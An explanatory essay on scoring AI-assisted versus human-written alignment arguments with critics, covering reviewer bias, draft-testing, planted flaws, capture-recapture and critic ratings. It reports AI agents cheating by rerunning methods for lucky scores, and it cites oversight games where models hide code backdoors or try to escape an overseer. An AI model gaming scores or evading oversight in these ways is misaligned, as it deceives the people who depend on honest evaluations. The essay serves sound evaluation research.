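AI critics make it easy to attack AI-written arguments far more than human-written ones, or the reverse. Biswas and colleagues used an AI system to review all 22,977 papers that reached AAAI's full review stage in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper. If a scorer sent AI-written arguments to a system like this and human-written ones to busy colleagues, the AI-written arguments would face many more objections. An AI judge could worsen this bias, since AI judges tend to overrate critiques written by models. If the same AI critics attack both sets of arguments, their low cost favors neither.

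Extra AI critics add fewer new points than extra human critics do, because AI critics partly repeat each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and finds that the points raised overlapped by 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. In the AAAI survey, participants rated the AI reviews as more thorough than human ones and better at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to overemphasize minor issues. About half of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

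The constant rate of 0.25 flaws per hour is therefore unrealistic for AI critics. They may find most of the flaws they can find very quickly, then find little or nothing more however long they run. Software also doesn't tire, so it should read the last argument as carefully as the first. People may read later arguments less carefully, which would favor those arguments, but none of these studies measured the effect of fatigue.

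### Do AI critics favor AI writing?

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers, and another DeepSeek model reviewed them alongside human papers. The AI paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. People then compared the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps and preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. The sample is small, and choosing the widest gaps may have picked out the reviewer's worst mistakes.

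Reviewers based on models from other companies showed the same preference, so it was not limited to DeepSeek's own style. But style did affect the scores. When Li and colleagues had a model reword 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

Sharma and colleagues initially found a similar bias in real reviews. Reviewers who used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than reviewers who didn't, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this 0.38-point gap shrank to about 0.10 points, which could be chance. Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the weak papers were AI-assisted. When GPT-4o wrote entire reviews on its own, it gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 out of 10.

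A critic that is lenient toward weak arguments can bias survival scores even without favoritism, because the side with more weak arguments benefits more. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models give higher ratings to their own text, but neither they nor Li and colleagues tested whether a critic misses more real flaws in arguments from its own model family.

### Testing drafts on the critic that will score them

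An author with access to the scoring critic can test drafts on it and submit only those that pass. Suppose an AI author and a human author each write 100 drafts, 40 of which are flawed. For each author, the critic always catches the same 24 flawed drafts and misses the other 16, and it never refutes a sound draft. Only the AI author tests drafts before submitting them.

| | Human author, no testing | AI author, drafts tested |
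|---|---|---|
| Drafts written | 100 | 100 |
| Drafts submitted | 100 | 76 |
| Submissions that survive scoring | 76 | 76 |
| Sound submissions | 60 | 60 |
| Survival score | 76% | 100% |
| Share of submissions that are sound | 60% | 79% |

The AI author's score is 24 points higher, but only 19 of those points reflect a real improvement in the set of arguments readers receive. Testing spared readers 24 bad drafts but produced no more good ones, so both authors end up with the same number of sound arguments. A scorer who wants to know how much good work each author does should therefore count them as equal.

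Adjusting for missed flaws can make the comparison worse. A scorer who knows that the critic catches 60% of flawed arguments would divide the human author's 24 refutations by 0.6 and correctly infer that 40 submissions were flawed. The same calculation for the AI author gives zero flawed submissions, but 16 were flawed. The adjusted scores would be 60% for the human and 100% for the AI, a gap of 40 points.

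This happens because the critic misses the same flaws every time. If it missed a random 40% of flaws on each attempt, it would catch more of the flawed drafts during scoring. The AI author's score would then be 87%, and 90% of the surviving drafts would be sound.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tried something similar in *Review Arcade*, but revised papers instead of discarding them. A model reviewed and edited 984 papers on language processing, up to ten times each. With only cosmetic edits allowed, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score from the same model and 22% with a lower one. Part of this was chance, since 27% of unedited papers scored higher and 28% scored lower when the model rescored them. The cosmetic edits had a small effect beyond chance. Instructions that permitted inventing results had a weaker effect, perhaps because the model rarely invented any or because its changes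 introduced inconsistencies. Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether the edited papers were any better.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result from a single automated rewrite, which raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points. They attribute the increase to style, but Hatzel and colleagues object that the instructions may also have encouraged substantial revisions.

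Li and colleagues also had their system revise papers that the AI reviewer had rejected. The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers at first and all of them after two rounds of revision. Some of this improvement was real. People checked 174 issues that the system could have fixed by editing the text and found that the first revision had improved 81 of them. But the 100% acceptance rate doesn't show whether the papers had problems the reviewer never raised.

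Authors can also take advantage of chance. Chen and colleagues caught their AI agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had mainly rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck.

### What counts as AI-assisted

Human authors can test drafts on AI critics too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that in a randomized experiment with 31,020 research manuscripts, AI feedback raised the share revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. If the human author in the table had used the same critic before submitting, they would also have scored 100%, with 79% of submissions sound. The difference between the two columns comes entirely from testing, not from who wrote the drafts.

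Using authors' text to sort them into AI-assisted and unassisted groups would not solve this. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that 81% of researchers use language models somewhere in their work, but their own word-frequency test detected substantial AI rewriting in only 3.31% of ICLR 2025 papers. The test relied on the vocabulary of older models and could have missed text from newer ones. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't reveal whether an author had asked an AI critic for objections.

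It would be more informative to record separately who had the idea, who wrote the argument and which critics attacked it before submission. What the human side may use depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how much AI tools help a team should compare people who have AI critics with people who don't. If the question is instead whether AI systems write arguments as well as people do, the developer should give both sides the same critics. Chen and colleagues compromised by letting the researchers use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas, but requiring them to come up with the concepts themselves.

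### Equal hours, equal cost or equal detection

The simplest fair rule is to attack every argument for the same number of hours. Hours are easy to record, and nobody has to estimate how good the critics are. The rule works well if the same people attack both sets of arguments and the flaws in each are equally hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that flaws in AI-made alignment research will be harder to spot. If critics found those flaws half as fast, at 0.125 per hour instead of 0.25, then after eight hours of attack 75% of the AI-assisted arguments would remain unrefuted, compared with 65% of the human ones, even though 60% of the arguments in each set were sound.

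Equal cost suits a developer with a fixed research budget, because money spent on checking arguments can't be spent on writing them. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while each AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, eight hours of writing costs $1,200 for a person and $32 for an AI system. If every argument also needs eight hours of attack by a human critic, the totals are $2,400 and $1,232. Using AI makes writing nearly 40 times cheaper but only roughly halves the cost of a checked argument. Comparing only critics' hours, which are the same in both cases, would hide these savings.

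Spending the same amount on different critics can still produce very different tests. For $1,200, a scorer could hire a human critic for eight hours or run an AI critic for 300 hours. Suppose the human critic finds flaws at the original rate of 0.25 per hour, and the AI critic misses the same 40% of flawed arguments however long it runs. If two piles had the same share of flawed arguments, the survival score would be 65% for the pile given to the human critic and 76% for the pile given to the AI critic.

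Under equal detection, critics attack each side's arguments until they would have caught the same share of the flawed ones. In the example with harder flaws, that would take 16 hours per AI-assisted argument and eight per human one. This is the right standard for comparing how sound two sets of arguments are, because equally sound sets then get equal scores, provided critics also wrongly refute sound arguments equally often on both sides. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires knowing how many flaws critics miss on each side.

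Equal detection doesn't guarantee that the scores show how large a difference is. If *s* is the share of sound arguments, *d* is the detection rate and critics never refute sound arguments,

survival score = 1 − *d*(1 − *s*)

The gap between two scores is therefore *d* times the real gap in soundness. If one set of arguments is 60% sound and another is 40% sound, two hours of attack per argument gives scores of 84% and 76%, a gap of eight points instead of 20. With eight hours per argument, the scores are 65% and 48%, a gap of 17 points.

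## Measuring the critics and correcting the score

A scorer can borrow methods from wildlife biology, medicine, software testing and chess to estimate how many flaws critics miss on each side. Each method depends on an assumption that may not hold for alignment arguments.

### Planting flaws

An experimenter can find out what critics miss by deliberately putting errors into some arguments and leaving matched copies, called controls, untouched. For example, the experimenter could delete the starting rate from the version of the toy argument with the correct formula. Critics then attack a mixture of altered arguments and controls without knowing which are which. The share of altered arguments they refute estimates the detection rate, and the share of controls they refute estimates the false refutation rate.

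With both rates, a scorer can work back from the share of arguments that survived to the share that are sound:

share sound = (share surviving − 1 + detection rate) / (detection rate − false refutation rate)

Suppose critics refute 40 of 50 arguments with planted flaws and 5 of 50 controls, and 58% of the arguments under study survive. The formula gives (0.58 − 0.20) / 0.70, so about 54% are sound. With only 50 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. That uncertainty alone would put the share of sound arguments between 43% and 60%.

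The calculation also assumes that critics catch natural flaws as often as planted ones. If they catch only half of the natural ones, the same 58% survival score means that 20% of the arguments are sound.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains flawed and correct solutions to hard problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. For each science question, GPT-4 drafted a wrong solution, and experts, most with PhDs, tried to make its errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. The experts changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 as they were, according to an extended version of the paper (*FindTheFlaws*, 2025). Correct solutions to the same questions serve as controls.

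Recchia and colleagues tested whether AI models could tell flawed solutions from correct ones, and whether they could name the error that the experts had identified. The table shows how often the best model named the right error, and how often human experts did where they took the test.

| Material | Source of the flaws | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 80% | 34% |
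| Science questions | Planted, mostly reworked by experts | 69% | Not tested |
| Mathematics and related problems | Planted by GPT-4, checked by people | 87% | Not tested |
| Explanations of programs, right verdict but wrong reasons | GPT-4's own mistakes | 40% | 26% |

The last row is probably closest to conceptual alignment arguments, because the critic has to find bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion. Some of the difficulty may come from the questions, since even the experts often disagreed about what was wrong. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

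A scorer should count a planted flaw as detected only if the critic names it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed solutions but worse at naming the errors. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had AI models review computer-chip designs written as code. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41%. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, though. When Recchia and colleagues showed a model the correct and flawed science solutions together, it agreed with the experts about the first error only 79% of the time, so a person should check the near misses.

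### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Software testers have argued about this for decades. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the use of planted defects to a 1972 proposal by Mills. It also cites a 1984 objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

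Mahmud's experiment supports the objection. Twelve AI models each reviewed two buggy versions of the same 42 chip designs, one with a natural bug left by an AI code generator and one with a bug planted by changing a single operator. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504, so they missed natural bugs about three times as often. They wrongly rejected correct designs at almost the same rate in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct designs were identical.

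Other comparisons show much larger gaps, but they are less controlled. The AI review system in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in the main claims of AI papers. When it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it caught the error in 16% or 26% of them, depending on how closely the review had to match the authors' explanation. But most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, and the system was designed for machine-learning papers. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that AI code reviewers' scores fell by 92% on samples with only real bugs, and recommends at least publishing results for planted and real bugs separately.

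Planted flaws can also be hard to find. In *FLAWS* (2025), AI models inserted 713 errors into machine-learning papers, and the best model at the time identified 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference papers, and two AI reviewers caught 12.1% of them. Telling the reviewers to cross-check claims raised this to 22.2%. Without that instruction, one model caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. Both models are well behind current ones.

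A detection rate therefore applies only to the critics, instructions and mix of flaws used in the test. If 90% of the planted flaws are arithmetic slips and most natural ones are unstated assumptions, the rate will be badly misleading. Planted flaws that look natural can still be an unrepresentative mix. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work and rated them as more plausible than real students' errors, but two kinds of mistake accounted for about two-thirds of the AI-written programs.

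An alternative is to use old arguments that people accepted until someone refuted them. Their flaws arose naturally, but critics may already know the refutations. Since someone eventually found these flaws, they may also be easier to find than flaws that remain undiscovered.

Controls can also be mislabeled. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) acknowledges that its supposedly clean programs may contain real bugs, so a critic who finds one is marked down for a false alarm. Mahmud found the opposite problem in six chip designs that had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. These designs accounted for half of all apparent misses until Mahmud removed them.

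For conceptual arguments, the best available controls are probably ones short enough for several experts to work through completely. The experts should recheck any control that critics refute. But critics may do better on short arguments than on the long ones the scorer is meant to assess.

### Estimating what two critics missed

The natural flaws that critics have found also help estimate how many they missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers began using this method, called capture-recapture, for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

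Suppose one critic finds 12 real flaws in a set of arguments, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's 12. If that critic also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total:

total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the critics found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about 4 remain. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this solution to George Pólya, who proposed it in 1975 for two proofreaders. If a text has *e* errors and the proofreaders find shares *p* and *q* of them, their lists should contain about *pe* and *qe* errors. If they work independently, about *pqe* errors will be on both lists. Multiplying *pe* by *qe* and dividing by *pqe* gives *e*.

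With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated software inspections and recommended Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or 19.4. The standard formula for its uncertainty, set out in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), gives a 95% range of about 14 to 25. The critics have already found 16, so between zero and nine might remain.

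Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If there are 10 more flaws that neither critic can recognize, the two lists stay the same. The estimate is still 20, but 14 flaws remain undetected instead of 4.

Even without complete blind spots, the method fails if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose two critics each have a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. On average, each critic finds 11 flaws, and about 8.3 of them are on both lists. Together the critics find 13.7 flaws, and the method estimates a total of 14.6, so it estimates that about one flaw is left when there are actually about 16.

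Briand and colleagues usually got underestimates of this kind when they tested several versions of the method on software requirements with 15 to 29 known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were rather inaccurate. The researchers recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but even that version can't count flaws nobody can see.

Two runs of the same AI critic are a particularly bad pair for estimating how many flaws remain. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts each on every design, and a model's five verdicts all agreed 93% to 94% of the time. Two lists of flaws from one such model would be nearly identical, so the formula would put the number of remaining flaws near zero.

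Some problems push the estimate up instead. If the critics specialize in different kinds of flaw, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. If a judge wrongly accepts two extra objections from each critic, the lists grow to 14 and 12, the overlap stays at 6, and the estimate rises from 20 to 28. If the judge's only error is that it twice misses that two differently worded objections describe the same flaw, the overlap falls from 6 to 4 and the estimate rises from 20 to 30.

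Agreement between critics can't replace a judge's ruling either. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents endorsed a reported security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, even though some of them were assigned to challenge the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Counting hours of attack

A survival score treats an argument that lasted two hours of critique the same as one that lasted eight. A better record includes how many hours critics spent on each argument before first refuting it. If critics stop after two hours without refuting an argument, the scorer knows only that it lasted at least that long, just as researchers know only a minimum survival time for patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends.

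In this invented example, the score and the hourly rate point in opposite directions.

| | Unassisted | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 40 | 40 |
| Longest attack allowed | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Refuted | 20, after 3 hours on average | 8, after 1 hour on average |
| Total hours of attack | 60 + 160 = 220 | 8 + 64 = 72 |
| Survival score | 50% | 80% |
| Refutations per hour of attack | 0.09 | 0.11 |

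The AI-assisted arguments have a much higher survival score, but critics refuted them slightly faster.

Dividing refutations by hours would correct the score if the rate stayed constant, but critics refute the easy targets first and then spend more and more of their time on sound arguments. In the earlier example of two equal piles, 60% of the arguments in each were sound. The pile that got two hours of attack per argument would have 0.086 refutations per hour, and the pile that got eight hours would have 0.056. Dividing by hours therefore reverses the bias and makes the pile with less scrutiny look worse.

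Comparing both sides over the same period avoids this. If 9 of the 20 refutations of unassisted arguments in the table came within two hours, then 31 of the 40 unassisted arguments lasted that long, nearly the same as the 32 of 40 with AI assistance.

When critics stop at many different times, a scorer can use the Kaplan-Meier method from medical statistics. For each hour, the scorer calculates what share of the arguments still under attack got through that hour. Multiplying the shares up to a given hour gives the estimated survival to that hour. If 90% get through the first hour and 95% of those still under attack get through the second, the estimated two-hour survival is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Plotted over time, these estimates form a survival curve. After enough hours the curve levels off, because the only arguments left are sound ones and ones with undetectable flaws, in proportions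 that can't be read from the curve.

The method also assumes that critics don't stop for reasons related to the argument's quality. If they give up early on arguments that look strong and continue with ones that look weak, the arguments still being critiqued are worse than average, and the curve falls too steeply. Setting the number of hours beforehand prevents this.

Hours are a poor measure of effort for AI critics. When Mahmud took a majority vote of five samples from the same model, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. But asking three of the weaker models to reason step by step before giving a verdict raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 points. A scorer should record the model, instructions and number of attempts for each AI critic, and draw separate curves for AI and human critics.

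### Rating critics and arguments on one scale

Chess ratings predict who will win from the strengths of both players. A scorer can do the same for critics and arguments:

log-odds that an attack lands = critic strength + effort term − argument robustness

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Suppose a critic of strength 1 spends an hour attacking an argument of robustness 2. If the effort term is zero for one hour, the log-odds are −1, and the attack has a 27% chance of succeeding. If each doubling of the time adds 0.5, four hours would raise the chance to 50%.

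The scorer enters a list of which critic attacked which argument, for how long and with what result. Software then finds the values for each critic's strength, each argument's robustness and the effect of extra time that best fit the results.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied a similar model to games in which one AI system tries to get past another that is overseeing it. Each AI model got one rating as an attacker and another as an overseer, and the overseer's chance of winning was

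1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points higher than the attacker would win ten times for every loss. In the debate game, the debaters count as attackers and the judge as the overseer. More capable models judged better than less capable ones but debated about as well. In another game, the attacker hid a backdoor in a program, meaning code that makes the program give a wrong answer to a particular input. In that game, capability helped attackers more than overseers.

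The backdoor game shows how a rating can mislead. More capable models got higher ratings because they more often made a backdoor that worked at all, not because they were better at hiding a working one. Similarly, a critic's rating could rise because the critic writes objections that judges find easier to follow, even if it finds no more flaws. Results also varied widely between games. Engels and colleagues estimate that, even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, oversight of a system 400 points more capable in general succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 9.4% in a game about an AI trying to escape. A critic's rating on programming problems therefore may not hold for alignment arguments.

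Critics have to attack arguments from both groups, because the ratings are only relative. Suppose critic A attacks only AI-assisted arguments and refutes 50% of them, while critic B attacks only unassisted ones and refutes 20%. Either the critics are equally strong and the AI-assisted arguments are weaker, or the arguments are equally robust and A is the stronger critic. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, since adding 1.39 to A's strength and to the robustness of every argument A attacked changes none of the predictions. To distinguish them, A can also attack some unassisted arguments for the same length of time. A should refute about 20% of these if the critics are equally strong, and about 50% if the arguments are equally robust.

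Using one number per critic also assumes that a stronger critic is stronger against every argument. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that chess-style ratings are uninformative for games like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one rival and loses to another. Critics can similarly differ in which flaws they catch. A doctor might always catch a missing starting rate and never a false assumption of independence, while an AI researcher does the reverse. If each attacks one argument of each kind, the model rates both critics equally and predicts a 50% chance of success for all four attacks, even though two are certain to succeed and two are certain to fail. Separate ratings for different kinds of flaw would help, but they require much more data.

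The board-game researchers set perfect play to zero, which gave their ratings a fixed reference point. They could do this because a program could play their game perfectly on the boards they used. No perfect critic of alignment arguments exists, but putting the same planted flaws and controls into every batch would provide a rougher reference point.

High robustness only means that these critics rarely persuade these judges that the argument is wrong. The empty claim that an approved plan "may still hide a dangerous error" would get an excellent rating, and an obfuscated argument might too, while a sound but clumsily worded argument could do badly.

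### Attacking old arguments again

Critics also change over time. An argument that survived in 2024 faced much weaker AI critics than one that survived in late 2026, so the two scores are not comparable. To separate better arguments from better critics, a scorer can have an old and a new panel attack both old and new arguments. These survival rates are invented:

| | Old panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
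| Old arguments | 70% | 45% |
| New arguments | 85% | 65% |

The new arguments did better than the old ones against both panels of critics, by 15 points with the old panel and 20 with the new one. Scoring each year's arguments with only that year's critics would show a drop from 70% to 65%, because the new critics were stronger.

The critics on the old panel must not have changed, but people learn, and companies update or withdraw their models. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments over two months and warned that some of the models might have changed in that time. Models with downloadable weights are safer because the scorer can keep an exact copy. But a familiar panel gets easier to satisfy as authors learn which objections it raises, which could explain some of the 15-point gain in the table.

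New critics may have an unfair advantage against old arguments if they have read a published refutation. Alharbi avoided a similar problem by testing models only on papers submitted after their training data ended. The scorer must also keep the exact text the first critics attacked. For accepted papers at the conference Alharbi studied, the public could usually see only the final version, not the one reviewers had read. A search of the Internet Archive recovered only 16 of the originals.

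It makes sense to retest some refuted arguments along with the survivors, because retesting only the survivors can lower an old set's score but can't correct a mistaken refutation.

### A design for comparing AI-assisted and human arguments

The following design combines these tools. It is a synthesis, not an established protocol, and its numbers are only illustrative.

The organizers choose 50 questions about AI safety and randomly assign authors to work with or without AI. Each question gets one argument written with AI and one written without, and all authors have the same number of hours. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) similarly paired AI-written and human-derived research proposals that answered the same question in the same format. The AI proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10, and the judges were rarely unanimous, so a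 small difference could easily go unnoticed with 50 pairs. Before anyone attacks an argument, its author writes down the exact claim and the decision it should support. Authors also log abandoned drafts and any critics they used.

An editor removes names and puts all the arguments into a common format. Alharbi found that changing the authors' institutions made no clear difference to how many errors two AI reviewers caught, but human critics may behave differently. At the end, critics guess which arguments had AI help. If they guess well, the editing did not hide the authorship.

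The organizers shouldn't tell critics how many arguments they expect to be flawed. In the extended version of *FindTheFlaws*, one doctor agreed with an AI model's answers 69% of the time. After hearing that the model did badly on these questions, the doctor agreed 58% of the time. The later questions might have been different, and a second group of doctors showed no such change, but withholding the information has no downside.

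The organizers hold back all twenty human critics until the authors have submitted their final texts, so nobody can test drafts on them. Every critic attacks equal numbers of arguments from both sides, in random order, for two hours each. Three critics attack each argument separately, and one successful refutation defeats it. AI critics also attack the same texts. They come from a developer whose models no author used, and the organizers report their results separately.

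For each side, the critics also receive 25 arguments with a planted flaw and 25 controls. These are made from extra arguments by the same authors, which experts have checked at length. Each side needs its own set because flaws in AI-assisted work may be harder to find. No critic sees both the flawed and control versions of the same argument. These 100 texts bring the total to 200. Three critics spending two hours on each text would take 1,200 hours, half of it to measure the critics, and cost $180,000 at $150 an hour.

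Judges who don't know which side an argument came from rate each objection's strength and centrality, using the rubric from Cooper and colleagues. An objection counts as a refutation if the product of the two ratings is 0.5 or more. A trial on some of the planted flaws and controls shows whether the critics do better than the judges would alone, as Elasky and colleagues recommend checking.

The results might look like this:

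| | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that survived | 31 of 50 (62%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Planted flaws detected | 15 of 25 (60%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Controls refuted | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Estimated share sound | 42% | 47% |

The AI-assisted side has the higher survival score, but it falls slightly behind after correction because critics caught fewer of the flaws planted in its arguments. Neither result shows which side is better. Counting only the uncertainty in the detection rates, the share of sound arguments could be anywhere from 2% to 58% with AI and from 26% to 55% without it. If critics had caught 60 of 100 planted flaws on the AI-assisted side, its range would still be about 28% to 51%. A convincing comparison would probably need several hundred planted flaws or a much larger real difference between the sides.

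The organizers should publish the raw scores, the corrected figures and these ranges, and list the detection rate for each kind of flaw. They should also show how the estimated shares of sound arguments change if natural flaws are harder to detect than planted ones. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) warns against comparing improvements in leftover error rates, such as the share of surviving arguments that are still flawed, between groups that started with different error rates. The organizers should date the results and keep the exact texts, objections and rulings so that new critics can attack the same arguments a year later.
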